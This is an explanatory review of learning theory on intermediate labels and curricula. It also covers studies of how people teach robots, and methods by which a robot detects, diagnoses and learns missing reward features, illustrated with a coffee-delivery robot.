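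Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure in two simulations. In the first, a simple machine reads a string of ten symbols and updates its internal state after each one. The learner has to predict whether the machine ends in a particular state, and the intermediate labels are the states it passes through. The measure predicted that a learner with these labels would need about 600 times fewer examples than one without them, and it actually needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer. The predicted gain was larger for longer strings, because a longer run shows more of how the machine works.

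The second simulation used a rule that multiplies each of the last eight digits by a weight, adds the results and writes 1 if the total is at least zero. The rule ran for 16 steps. The measure predicted a sixfold saving, and the saving in the simulation was about fivefold.

These figures count examples, but a labelled example takes more work to produce. In the first simulation, each one contains ten states instead of one answer, so the teacher still provides roughly 10 to 100 times fewer labels. In the second, each contains 16 digits instead of one, so the teacher provides about three times as many labels even with five times fewer examples. Writing the labels by hand would be well worth the effort in the first problem but probably not in the second. The teacher could also label only the earlier states, since they provided most of the information in the first simulation.

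### How far the two can differ

In the models so far, every step is certain. People's choices are not, and neither are the words a language model picks. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, let the rule set a probability for each digit and draw the digit at random. The learner has to estimate the probability of the final answer. They proved a general limit on how much the steps can save:

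examples without steps ≤ constant × (number of steps ÷ allowed error) × (1 + examples with steps)

With ten steps and an allowed error of 0.01, a learner that sees only answers needs at most about 1,000 times as many examples as one taught in stages, up to a constant factor. Some classes of rules reach this limit, so it can't be lowered for all classes.

The limit compares the two learners at slightly different accuracies: the learner that sees the steps is allowed a fixed multiple of the other's error. There is no limit when both must reach the same accuracy, because Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed classes for which the ratio is arbitrarily large. They designed each class for one particular accuracy, so these examples are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

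A more natural case in the same paper uses the logistic curve, which the Bradley-Terry rule also uses to turn a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In this case, the rule to be learned weighs the last d digits to set the probability of the next one. When the rule runs for d² steps, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d if the learner sees the steps, and to d² if it sees only the answers. For a rule that looks back over 100 digits, seeing the steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

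### Enough data but no fast way to use it

A well-made sudoku has only one solution, so its clues contain all the information a solver needs, but finding that solution can still take a long search. Learning similarly has a statistical difficulty, which is how many examples it takes to determine which rule is right, and a computational difficulty, which is how long it takes to find that rule from the examples.

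Showing a learner the intermediate steps doesn't always reduce the number of mistakes it makes. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) studied a learner that guesses each answer, sees the correction and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. For rules that write 1 when a weighted sum of the last d digits is high enough, the number of mistakes grows as d², regardless of how many steps lead to the answer or whether the corrections include them. For some other classes of rules, seeing the steps does help, but even without them the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps.

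The same weighted-sum rules are easy to find when the learner sees the steps. Joshi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can find them from answers alone, provided that certain assumptions from cryptography hold. A learner that sees the steps can also find the logistic rules in a reasonable time, which would be impossible from answers alone if a well-known problem about noisy data is as hard as researchers believe.

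An owner's robot might therefore learn badly from recorded deliveries alone, even if the recordings contain enough information. A few labels could help where more recordings might not. But these are worst-case results, and real preferences may be much easier to learn than the hardest rules in the class.

### When order alone helps

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that changing only the order of the examples can help. An input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of a few of these values, called a parity function, and the learner has to find out which ones count.

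Most of the inputs are dense, with about half of their values being −1, and no single value in them gives any clue to the answer. A few inputs are sparse, with mostly +1s, and these do contain clues. If 10 percent of the values in the sparse inputs are −1 and six values count, multiplying a value by the answer and averaging over many sparse inputs gives about 0.33 for a value that counts and 0.21 for one that doesn't. With dense inputs, both averages are zero.

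A network that trains on the sparse inputs first can use this difference to pick out the right values. If it sees all the inputs in random order, the dense ones obscure the difference. Abbe and colleagues proved that training on sparse inputs first takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d. If fewer than one input in d⁴ is sparse, random order takes at least about d² steps. For 100 values, that is about 100 steps versus at least 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof for random order assumes some noise in training, which hides very small differences.

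This curriculum saves computing time but not data. With 100 values, fewer than one input in 100 million would be sparse, so the theorem requires a pool of more than ten billion inputs to contain enough sparse ones. A teacher who can make easy examples doesn't need such a large pool. The robot's owner, for example, can clear the table instead of waiting for a day when it is empty.

### When order makes no difference

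*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) analyses a problem in which half of the input features are irrelevant. In the easy examples, the irrelevant features hardly vary, so they interfere less with learning. When the learner was trained on each example only once, starting with the easy ones sped up learning but barely improved final accuracy.

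When the learner instead trained on each stage's data until it stopped improving, the order had no effect. The error in this problem is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so the learner ends up at the lowest point for the last set of data, wherever the easy examples left it. The benefit returned when Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the earlier solution.

Order can therefore help only if the early lessons have a lasting effect. In the parity problem they do, because the network first finds the values that affect the answer and then builds on them within a limited number of steps. For the robot, it depends on the stage. Finding the weights for a fixed list of features under the Bradley-Terry rule is a bowl-shaped problem, so the order of the owner's comparisons makes no difference if the robot refits its weights to all of them at the end. The order could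 matter in training a neural network to compute the features, because that problem is not bowl-shaped.

Sometimes a learner needs easy examples but doesn't need to see them first. If you are told that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, you also have to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied an abstract task that chains together k pairs of such look-ups. In each pair, the question supplies one fact and the learner has to have memorised the other. If a learner trains only on full-length questions, the data or computing time it needs grows exponentially with k. This holds for a broad family of methods used to model ordinary neural network training. When the researchers added shorter questions, the growth was guaranteed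 to be only polynomial, whether the short questions came first or were mixed in with the longer ones.

The short questions work much like intermediate labels, since their answers show the learner how to do part of a longer chain. A learner can also choose which labels to ask for. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner breaks a chain of T steps into shorter stretches, asks for the state at selected points, learns the short stretches and joins them together. Labelling every step takes at least T labels, but the number this method needs grows more slowly than any power of T. The method works because the same rule applies at every step and each state contains everything about the past that matters for the next state, which may not be true of a person's preferences.

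### What carries over to preferences

In the models of reasoning, a learner without intermediate labels sees nothing between the question and the answer. A delivery robot, by contrast, sees its whole path and lacks only its owner's opinion of each part. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this situation, assuming that the reward for a path is the sum of the rewards for its steps. It compares a learner that sees every step's reward with one that sees only the total, and finds that learning from the total is no harder, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The paper extends this result to comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

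The result requires every situation and action the robot will later need to appear often enough in the data, though not necessarily in the same delivery. The data fails this condition if the owner always carries the cup low and the robot later has to carry it high. The polynomial factors can also be large. In Jia and colleagues' bound for learning from totals, the data needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps.

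The same bound grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions the learner considers, so taught concepts could save data by reducing that number, even if the robot sees the whole path. The logarithm is about 5.5 for the 242 preferences in Hwang and colleagues' mug task, and about 222,000 for the functions a small network with 10,000 32-bit weights can represent. Networks often learn from far less data than such bounds suggest, so the ratio of these figures doesn't predict how much data an owner would save. Robotics researchers have measured the savings in experiments.

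All of this assumes the taught concepts are right. Altabaa and colleagues describe a learner whose class contains a rule that gets every answer right but no rule that reproduces the intermediate labels. If the learner tries to match both the labels and the answers, it fails on every example whichever rule it picks, so it has no reason to prefer the good one. It would learn normally if it ignored the labels. The same problem could arise if an owner marks a delivery as "near the laptop" whenever it makes her nervous, and her nervousness depends on something the robot's camera can't see. Engineers can check for this by holding back some of her comparisons and testing whether the robot predicts them better with her labels or without them.

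Even correct labels can make learning harder if two people teach with different concepts. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who always reach the same answer by different correct steps. If each teacher covers different questions, and it is hard to tell from a question who would cover it, learning can become computationally hard again even with two teachers. This difficulty disappears if the learner can choose which teacher to ask as it learns. A couple who share a robot could run into this problem if one of them teaches it distance from the laptop and the other teaches it which side of the table to use.

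A concept that nobody teaches causes a different kind of error. For a whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give this limit:

P(failure) ≤ 2 × (sum of the failure rates of the parts) + P(failure although every part works)

They assume that the last term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. For preferences, the term covers everything the owner cares about that the taught concepts leave out, and teaching those concepts better does not reduce it.

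Suppose she also wants the cup kept low, with a weight of 2 on lowness, but has taught the robot only about the laptop. She compares two paths that are equally far from the laptop, with lowness scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, she chooses the lower path about 73% of the time. The robot predicts 50% because its only feature has the same value for both paths, and a thousand more comparisons would not change that. A robot that learns directly from the positions of its arm would predict worse at first, but with enough varied comparisons it could learn that height matters and predict better than the robot that was taught about the laptop.

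## Finding out which concept the learner lacks

A robot with only a laptop feature will keep misjudging deliveries that differ in height, however many comparisons its owner makes. Before she can teach it about height, she or the robot has to detect that a concept is missing. The owner can guess by watching the robot, or the robot can check whether its features explain her corrections. Studies of human teachers give reasons to doubt the owner's guess, although most of them concern how robots learn rather than which concepts robots lack. The robot's check can show that something is missing but can't identify the concept, and it sometimes fails to detect the gap.

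### Three ways a demonstration can fail

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) traces much bad teaching to the teacher's estimate of what the robot can already do. She bases this estimate on her expectations and the attempts she has seen the robot make, and uses it to choose what to demonstrate next.

If the teacher overestimates the robot, she stops too early and leaves situations that it can't handle, which Sena and Howard call undemonstrated states. If she underestimates how much the robot gained from each demonstration, she repeats herself. They call these repeats ambiguous demonstrations, though "redundant" would be clearer because they add almost nothing new. Teachers also give incorrect demonstrations, for example by reaching for the wrong object. Sena and Howard attribute these to poor control of the arm or a lapse of attention,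 so they don't show that the teacher has misjudged the learner.

They measure how efficiently someone teaches by dividing the share of situations the robot can handle afterwards by the number of demonstrations. A teacher who gets the robot to succeed in 90% of situations with nine demonstrations has an efficiency of 10%.

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm through a flat maze with two obstacles. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers divided into 140 points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. In another round, after each demonstration they saw a map of the robot's predicted path from every starting point, with successes in green and failures in red. With the map, everyone taught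 the robot to reach the goal from nearly every starting point.

Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but it is a 76% increase, to about 1.8 times the original figure. Rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median only to 14%, not significantly better than the map alone. Each person taught under all three conditions, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

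### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

Few real tasks can be shown on a map. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. They worked in four groups of nine, and each person taught the task from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The groups differed in what they saw the robot do while they taught it.

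| What the teachers saw | Mean efficiency | Efficiency in the third session | Redundant demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the session ended | 12.8% | 11.4% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The robot trying plants they chose themselves | 15.3% | 13.7% | 39 | 485 |
| The robot trying the four corners and the centre of the tray | 23.5% | 27.0% | 6 | 827 |

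The last two columns are totals for each group. Only the group that saw the corners and the centre did significantly better than the others. Repeating the last demonstration shows the robot only in the situation the teacher has just taught, so it doesn't reveal how well the lesson generalizes. The repeat did help people catch slips, and the group that saw it was the only one that never demonstrated the wrong plant. Letting people choose their own tests helped little, probably because beginners don't know which tests are informative.

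The gain in efficiency may come partly from this group giving fewer demonstrations, if the early ones teach the most. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so watching five after every demonstration took more than two minutes, which left time for at most seven demonstrations in a session. Although the feedback made each demonstration more useful, it didn't produce more capable robots in the time allowed. This group left the most plants that the robot couldn't pick.

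In both experiments, people misjudged how far the robot would generalise, which is a mistake about how it learns. The robot already had the concepts it needed, because Sena and Howard had given it the relevant reference points, such as the positions of the plant and the bin. An owner could make the same mistake even if she knew that her robot had no concept of height.

The same remedy probably works here, though. If she only watches the robot deliver coffee across her usual table, she can't tell whether it avoids the laptop or the place where the laptop usually sits. She has to see it work after somebody has moved the laptop.

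### Comparing what the teacher meant with what the robot learned

A teacher's mental model of a learner is what the teacher believes about how the learner works and what it knows. Mental model mismatch is the difference between those beliefs and the truth. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure this mismatch while people taught a virtual robot.

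The robot had to solve a variant of sudoku with tokens of three colours, three shapes and three sizes. No colour, shape or size may appear twice in any row or column. The robot needed concepts such as "blue" and "three different shapes". In each round, the teacher placed three tokens in front of it. If all three were blue, it learned "blue", and if they all had different shapes, it learned "different shapes". The teacher also wrote down what she was trying to teach in at most ten words. The robot never received these words, but a language model matched them to the list of concepts. The mismatch for a round is

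mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts the robot learned ÷ all concepts it learned)

If the robot learns nothing in a round, the mismatch is 1. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens. The robot learns "small", and the mismatch is also 1.

Another example doesn't fit the formula. A teacher wants to teach different shapes and different colours, but her tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only "different colours". Richter and colleagues give this round a mismatch of 0.5, but their formula gives 0 because the one concept the robot learned was intended. Dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended gives 0.5, and seems more sensible here.

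The study recruited 150 people online and divided them into three groups of 50. Each person had up to 25 rounds and saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. The group given feedback based on the mismatch score taught an average of 10.52 concepts out of 13. The group told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round taught 9.54, and the group given no such feedback taught 8.88. The mismatch group's advantage over the no-feedback group is fairly well supported. Its advantage over the group with simpler feedback is barely significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and would not be significant in the more usual two-sided test.

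People in the mismatch group didn't think they understood the robot better. Asked on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues suggest that the score helped because people got no praise when the robot learned something by accident, so they had less reason to persist with a bad method. That is plausible, but the paper reports only concepts taught and questionnaire answers. It doesn't compare mismatch scores between the groups, so the evidence that the feedback reduced the mismatch is indirect.

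This study is also about how the robot learns. The participants knew that the robot lacked concepts because the instructions asked them to teach it some. Their answers suggest that they struggled to work out which tokens would convey a concept.

### What people think a robot needs

People who teach a robot adapt to its quirks as they go, which makes it hard to see what they would have done otherwise. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) therefore had 34 people watch robots learn without being able to intervene. A cleaning robot had to reach patches of dirt and an exit without hitting vases, and a robot arm had to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient. Each person saw both robots early, midway and late in training, and wrote down each time how they would help the robot learn. The 204 answers are openly available.

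Many answers described familiar kinds of teaching, such as praise, correction and demonstration. Others proposed changing the robot, for example by adding a sensor that detects large objects, or changing the task by removing some of the vases. People also distinguished persistent faults from occasional glitches, and compared the robot's performance with its earlier performance and with what the task required.

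In the answers most relevant to missing concepts, people wanted to give the robot knowledge. They suggested giving it a map, telling it where the dirt and the vases were, or making clear which object was the medicine. Hilpert and colleagues infer that people assume a robot has an internal picture of the world that can absorb stated facts. Both robots in the videos learned by trial and error from rewards and had no way to take in a sentence, so people partly misjudged how they learned.

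Some of these answers also imply a belief about what the robot knew. For example, someone who wants to tell it where the vases are presumably thinks it doesn't know. The researchers collected these beliefs but didn't check whether they were right. One investigator did the main sorting of the answers, and colleagues reviewed the categories.

None of the three studies asked people which concept a learner lacked and then checked their answers. Researchers could easily test this directly by removing one feature from a robot's list, letting people watch it work and asking them what it fails to take into account. Until somebody does this, the evidence that owners would guess wrong is only suggestive.

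### Comparing a push with the cheapest push

A robot has an advantage over its teacher in this search because it has direct access to its own list of features. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues used this access to build a test for missing features. When a person pushes the robot's arm during a delivery, the robot calculates how the push changes its path and how much each known feature changes. It then looks for the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something not on the list.

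confidence = constant ÷ (squared effort of her push − squared effort of the cheapest push)

The constant depends on how many directions she can push in and on how much people are assumed to dislike effort. It can be set to 1 for an example.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the cup. The owner pushes the arm down with a strength of 1 and sideways with a strength of 2, so her squared effort is 1² + 2² = 5. The sideways part doesn't change the height, so a push straight down with a strength of 1 would have had the same effect on it, with a squared effort of 1. The excess is 4 and the confidence is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If she pushes almost straight down instead, her squared effort might be 5 and that of the weakest push with the same effect on the height 4.8. The excess is then 0.2 and the confidence is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

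The formula comes from the rule used elsewhere in reward learning to link rewards to choices. A common version of the rule multiplies every reward by a number that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. With a multiplier of 5, a person choosing between two paths picks the one whose reward is higher by 1 about 99% of the time. With a multiplier of 0.25, she picks it about 56% of the time. Earlier methods fixed this number in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it from each push, and treat a low estimate as a sign that the robot's features don't explain what the person is doing.

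To find out what counts as low confidence, the researchers asked 12 people to push the robot to correct either the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person, one at a time. They then recalculated the confidence with different features on the robot's list, and it was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to change. They used the recordings to estimate how often each level of confidence occurs for explained and unexplained pushes. With these estimates, the robot can turn a new confidence value into a probability that its list explains the push.

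For example, suppose confidence is 0.25 or lower in 60% of unexplained pushes and 20% of explained ones. If both kinds of push are equally likely, one push with confidence that low raises the probability of a missing feature from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. A second, independent push with confidence that low raises it to 90%.

The robot uses the probability to decide how much to learn. When it is certain that its features explain the push, it adjusts their weights as usual. When it is less certain, it adjusts them less, and when it is certain that the features don't explain the push, it leaves the weights alone.

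Another 12 people tried this on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they had to correct, the robot with the test ended up significantly closer to the wanted behaviour than one that learned equally from every push. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the test, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

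Those ratings make sense, because the test only prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the test, says that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

### Clumsy pushes and false explanations

An owner who only wants the cup lower might still push at an awkward angle, with a strength of 1 downwards and 2 sideways. The confidence is then 0.25 again, the same as if she wanted something the robot doesn't know about. The participants who lowered the cup gradually to the table also looked hard to explain, even though the robot had a height feature.

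The test result also depends on how hard the owner pushes. If she pushes in almost the same direction as in the second example but about three times as hard, the squared efforts become 50 and 48 instead of 5 and 4.8. The excess grows from 0.2 to 2 and the confidence drops from 5 to 0.5, although her aim is no worse. An impatient owner could therefore seem harder to understand than a gentle one. Calibrating the test on real pushes helps only if those pushes cover the range of strengths the robot will meet.

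Averaging over several attempts also helps. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a delivery that avoided the laptop, and the robot had a laptop feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 together, the robot was less confident than with a single good demonstration, but it still identified the right feature. Averaging doesn't help if an owner always pushes at the same awkward angle, because repetition then strengthens the false alarm.

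The opposite error is more dangerous because the robot has no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the owner wants the cup kept away from her body, which the robot has no feature for, and the laptop is beside her. Pushing the cup away from her then also pushes it away from the laptop. The squared efforts might be 5 and 4.8, close enough that the robot is confident and raises the weight on the laptop. This happened with the participants who were protecting their clothes and happened to steer clear of the laptop. If she moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the laptop feature can't explain the pushes she makes to keep the cup away from her body.

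A longer list of features makes this error more likely. The smallest push has to reproduce the change in every feature on the list, so each added feature leaves fewer pushes to choose from. An arm with seven joints and seven independent features would leave roughly one push, the one the owner made, and the excess would always be close to zero. Bobu and colleagues avoided this by testing each feature separately, but a longer list is still more likely to include one that fits by accident. They acknowledge that with a very flexible model, such as a large network, some explanation may always fit a single correction. Only many varied corrections can then reveal that a feature is missing.

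Low confidence can also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people choose. If an owner steers the arm around an obstacle that she wrongly thinks is there, the robot's confidence will be low, but no new feature would help.

### Missing or only misplaced

A robot may have learned about the laptop while the laptop was in the middle of the table. When the owner moves it to the edge and pushes the arm away from it, the robot's feature doesn't react, because it still marks the middle. The test then flags a missing concept, and she has to teach the robot about the laptop again. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that treats every such case as a missing feature will keep adding features, which can lead it to false conclusions later.

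Their method adds a step for when no feature explains a push. The robot shifts both its original path and the corrected one to where the object used to be, then repeats the test there. If one of its features now explains the push, that feature probably belongs to the object that moved, so the robot moves the feature to the object's new position. If no feature does, the robot asks the person for data about a new one.

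In one simulated example, a table held a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both of the robot's features were zero along the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the person's push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero on both. For the vase feature, the smallest push with the same effect was no push at all, so all of the person's effort was excess and the confidence was low. For the laptop feature, the smallest such push was as large as the real one, and the confidence was high.

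This method distinguishes two of the faults that make a robot carry coffee over a laptop, but the evidence comes from a single simulated scene with no participants. The method also assumes that each push concerns one feature. If the robot doesn't know which object has moved, it has to try the possibilities in turn. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the robot could treat an unfamiliar object in the same way, for example by testing whether a phone calls for the same behaviour as the laptop, though they didn't try this. They leave open how to recognise a feature that the robot learned wrongly from too little data. If the laptop feature were faulty in this way, the robot could shift it to the right place and still avoid too wide an area.

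### Known but neglected

Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the owner's demonstrations provide little information about it. For example, she may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that she passes the laptop at varying distances. A standard learner infers that she doesn't care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a way to check whether that inference is right.

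The method first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose that in four deliveries the cup scores 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.75 for being upright, and 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for distance from the laptop. The variance is below 0.0001 for uprightness and 0.1 for distance. The person demonstrating evidently controlled the cup's angle, and either didn't care about the distance or didn't attend to it.

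Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot simulates many paths for comparison, some that take a feature into account and some that ignore it. If a variance of 0.1 is nine times as common among paths that ignore the laptop as among those that take it into account, and both cases were equally likely to begin with, the probability that she neglected it is 90%. The robot makes this comparison for every possible set of neglected features. Five features give 32 sets, but 20 give more than a million, so a language model first picks out the features likely to matter for the task.

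The robot then uses a fixed template to tell her that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more deliveries with that in mind. If she now keeps well away from the laptop, she cares about the distance, and if the distance still varies, she probably doesn't. In simulation, these targeted requests recovered the intended reward better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. This agrees with the nursery experiment, where watching the robot helped people little unless somebody else had chosen what it should attempt.

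The method looks for features that vary widely, so it would miss the coincidence that caused trouble for the first robot in this story. If an owner keeps every cup low out of habit, cup height varies very little, and the robot would take this as a sign that she cares about height and have no reason to ask. The method also works only if the neglected feature is already on its list. It can find a concept that the robot has but hasn't connected to the preference, but it can't measure variance in a concept the robot lacks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of detection to choose preference comparisons, also starts from a given list of candidate features.

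### When the robot should ask

Bobu and colleagues propose a simple rule for demonstrations and corrections. The robot considers every combination of weights on its features and estimates how reliable the person would have to be under each. If the most probable reliability is below a threshold for every combination, none of them explains the person's behaviour, and the robot should stop and ask. They recommend stopping to ask when a person and a robot share a task. When the robot works alone and is only occasionally pushed, they think it may be better to ignore the push and carry on.

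A robot can safely disregard a push only if its current behaviour is acceptable. If its owner pushes the arm away from a child, the robot has reason to obey, whether or not it can explain the push. It would be better for the robot to follow the push for the moment, leave its weights unchanged and ask about it afterwards. In Bobu and colleagues' 2022 procedure, the robot requests feature traces when a push reveals a gap in its feature list.

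The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Asking is worthwhile when

probability of a missing feature × cost of learning the wrong lesson > cost of the question

If a question takes a minute of the owner's time and a wrong lesson takes her ten minutes to undo, the robot should ask whenever the probability of a missing feature is above 10%. After the single push in the earlier example, that probability was 75%, so the robot should already ask. If a mistake could hurt somebody, it should ask at an even lower probability. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that a robot in a safety-critical task should be more confident before it assumes that an existing feature explains a correction.

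Features that don't matter to the owner also vary widely between her demonstrations, and a robot that asked about all of them would wear out her patience. This is another reason *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a language model to narrow the list. But the robot may then never ask about an unusual concern. If the model rules out houseplants as irrelevant to carrying coffee, an owner who worries about hers will have to mention them herself.

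If a robot may have neglected a feature it already represents, it can ask its owner about that feature by name. If it lacks the feature, it can only report that height and distance from the laptop don't explain why she pushed it. The owner still has to supply the missing concept, but remembering why she pushed the robot is easier than working out from its movements what it fails to represent.

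## Teaching a robot a concept, then the preference

Suppose the owner remembers that she pushed the arm because the cup was passing over her laptop, and the robot has no feature for this. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) lets her teach the feature with feature traces instead of writing it as a formula, which few owners would want to do. Two research groups have compared FERL with direct preference learning and reached opposite conclusions about teaching a missing feature.

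### Turning movements into a feature

The owner could teach a feature by giving the robot a number for each of many positions. Bobu and colleagues decided against this because people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on their preferences, and the robot would need very many such numbers. In a feature trace, the owner instead moves the arm away from the laptop. The trace only has to go in the right direction, and the method assumes that the feature never rises along the way.

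The robot then gets a comparison from every pair of recorded states in a trace, since the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 pairs, so ten traces give 4,650 comparisons. The robot also assumes that all ten traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The ten starts make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs with equal values, and the ten ends make another 45, for a total of 90.

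The large number of ordered pairs overstates how much the owner has told the robot. If the first state ranks above the second and the second above the third, the first must rank above the third, so 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 435. Ten traces therefore contain about 300 separate comparisons. (*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the earlier paper on the method, gives an average of 39 states per trace instead of 31, which would make 7,410 ordered pairs.)

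The feature is a small neural network that takes the state and outputs a number. Training applies the Bradley-Terry rule to feature values instead of rewards, which gives P(A above B), the probability that state A has a higher feature value than state B.

Each kind of pair has its own loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

- ordered pair, with A earlier than B: −ln P(A above B)
- equal pair: −ln P(A above B) − ln P(B above A)

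For an ordered pair, the loss is 0.31 if the network gives the earlier state a value 1 higher than the later state, and 1.31 if it gives the earlier state a value 1 lower, so training pushes the values into the order of the trace. For an equal pair, the loss is 1.39 when the values match and 1.63 when they differ by 1, so training pulls them together.

The data has only 90 equal pairs, compared with 4,650 ordered pairs, so training could produce a feature that starts each trace at a different value. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues put each equal pair into the data five times and multiplied its loss by 10. This gives the equal pairs a total weight of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500, close to that of the ordered pairs.

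The pairs don't determine how quickly the feature falls between the start and the end of a trace, because any function that keeps falling along the trace fits them. An owner who cares a lot about the first 10 centimetres and little about the next 20 can't show this with ordinary traces. She can, however, label the start or end of a trace with a percentage, for example marking the start as 50% if the feature is at half strength there.

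### How good the taught features are

An expert who knew the method taught a real robot arm six features, and the researchers compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach. Many of these positions were far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from a laptop that stayed in one place. When the test would put the laptop somewhere new, the expert gave traces with the laptop in several positions. The hardest feature discouraged the robot from passing over or between two objects, and the robot learned only the feature's general shape.

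The robot's full record of a moment contained 27 position coordinates and nine numbers for the hand's orientation. When the network received all 36 numbers, it picked up coincidences between them and learned two features badly: distance from a laptop in a new place, and distance from a person. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore gave the network only positions or only orientations, depending on which were relevant to the feature. An automatic method for making this choice was right about 85% of the time. A feature trace can thus contain the same kind of coincidence as a full delivery, and the researchers removed part of it by choosing the inputs by hand.

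### Fitting the weight

The new feature still needs a weight. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot adjusts each weight by comparing a path the person wanted with a path it planned itself:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total on her path − feature total on the robot's path)

When the robot returns to a push that it couldn't explain, it bends the rest of its planned path to fit the correction. Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 10 on the original path and 4 on the bent one. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on closeness goes from 0 to −0.6, so when the robot plans again, it favors paths farther from the laptop. It changes only the weight of the new feature because it assumes that people correct one thing at a time.

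If the robot started with no features, it learns the weights from complete deliveries instead. It compares the average feature totals in the owner's deliveries with those in its own plans, adjusts the weights, plans again and repeats this 50 times.

### One missing feature

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one feature that mattered and one that didn't, the cup's angle. It lacked another feature that mattered equally, which was distance from the laptop in one task, height above the table in another and distance from a person in the third.

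The direct learner also received the two known features. Experts gave it up to ten demonstrations, chosen to be as informative as possible and averaging 61 states each. FERL received a correction and up to ten traces averaging 31 states each. The researchers rescaled the learned and true rewards to the same range and measured the difference between them at 10,000 positions. They also had the robot plan paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions and scored the paths with the true reward.

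FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data, and its paths were better too. Its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew. The direct learner's error did not fall with more demonstrations, and it varied a great deal depending on which ones were used. The direct learner may simply have had far too little data, and Bobu and colleagues accept that many more demonstrations might close the gap. The result therefore supports FERL when a person can give only about ten examples.

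### From one feature to three

When the robot started with no features, FERL's advantage depended on how many features the reward contained. The researchers again gave the direct learner more recorded states, although FERL's teacher had to make slightly more separate movements.

| Features in the true reward | Direct learner's data | FERL's data | Which robot behaved better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above table | 10 demonstrations (about 640 states) | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | About equal |
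| Height, distance from laptop | 20 demonstrations (about 1,280 states) | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) | FERL |
| Height, distance from laptop, distance from person | 30 demonstrations (about 1,920 states) | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) | FERL |

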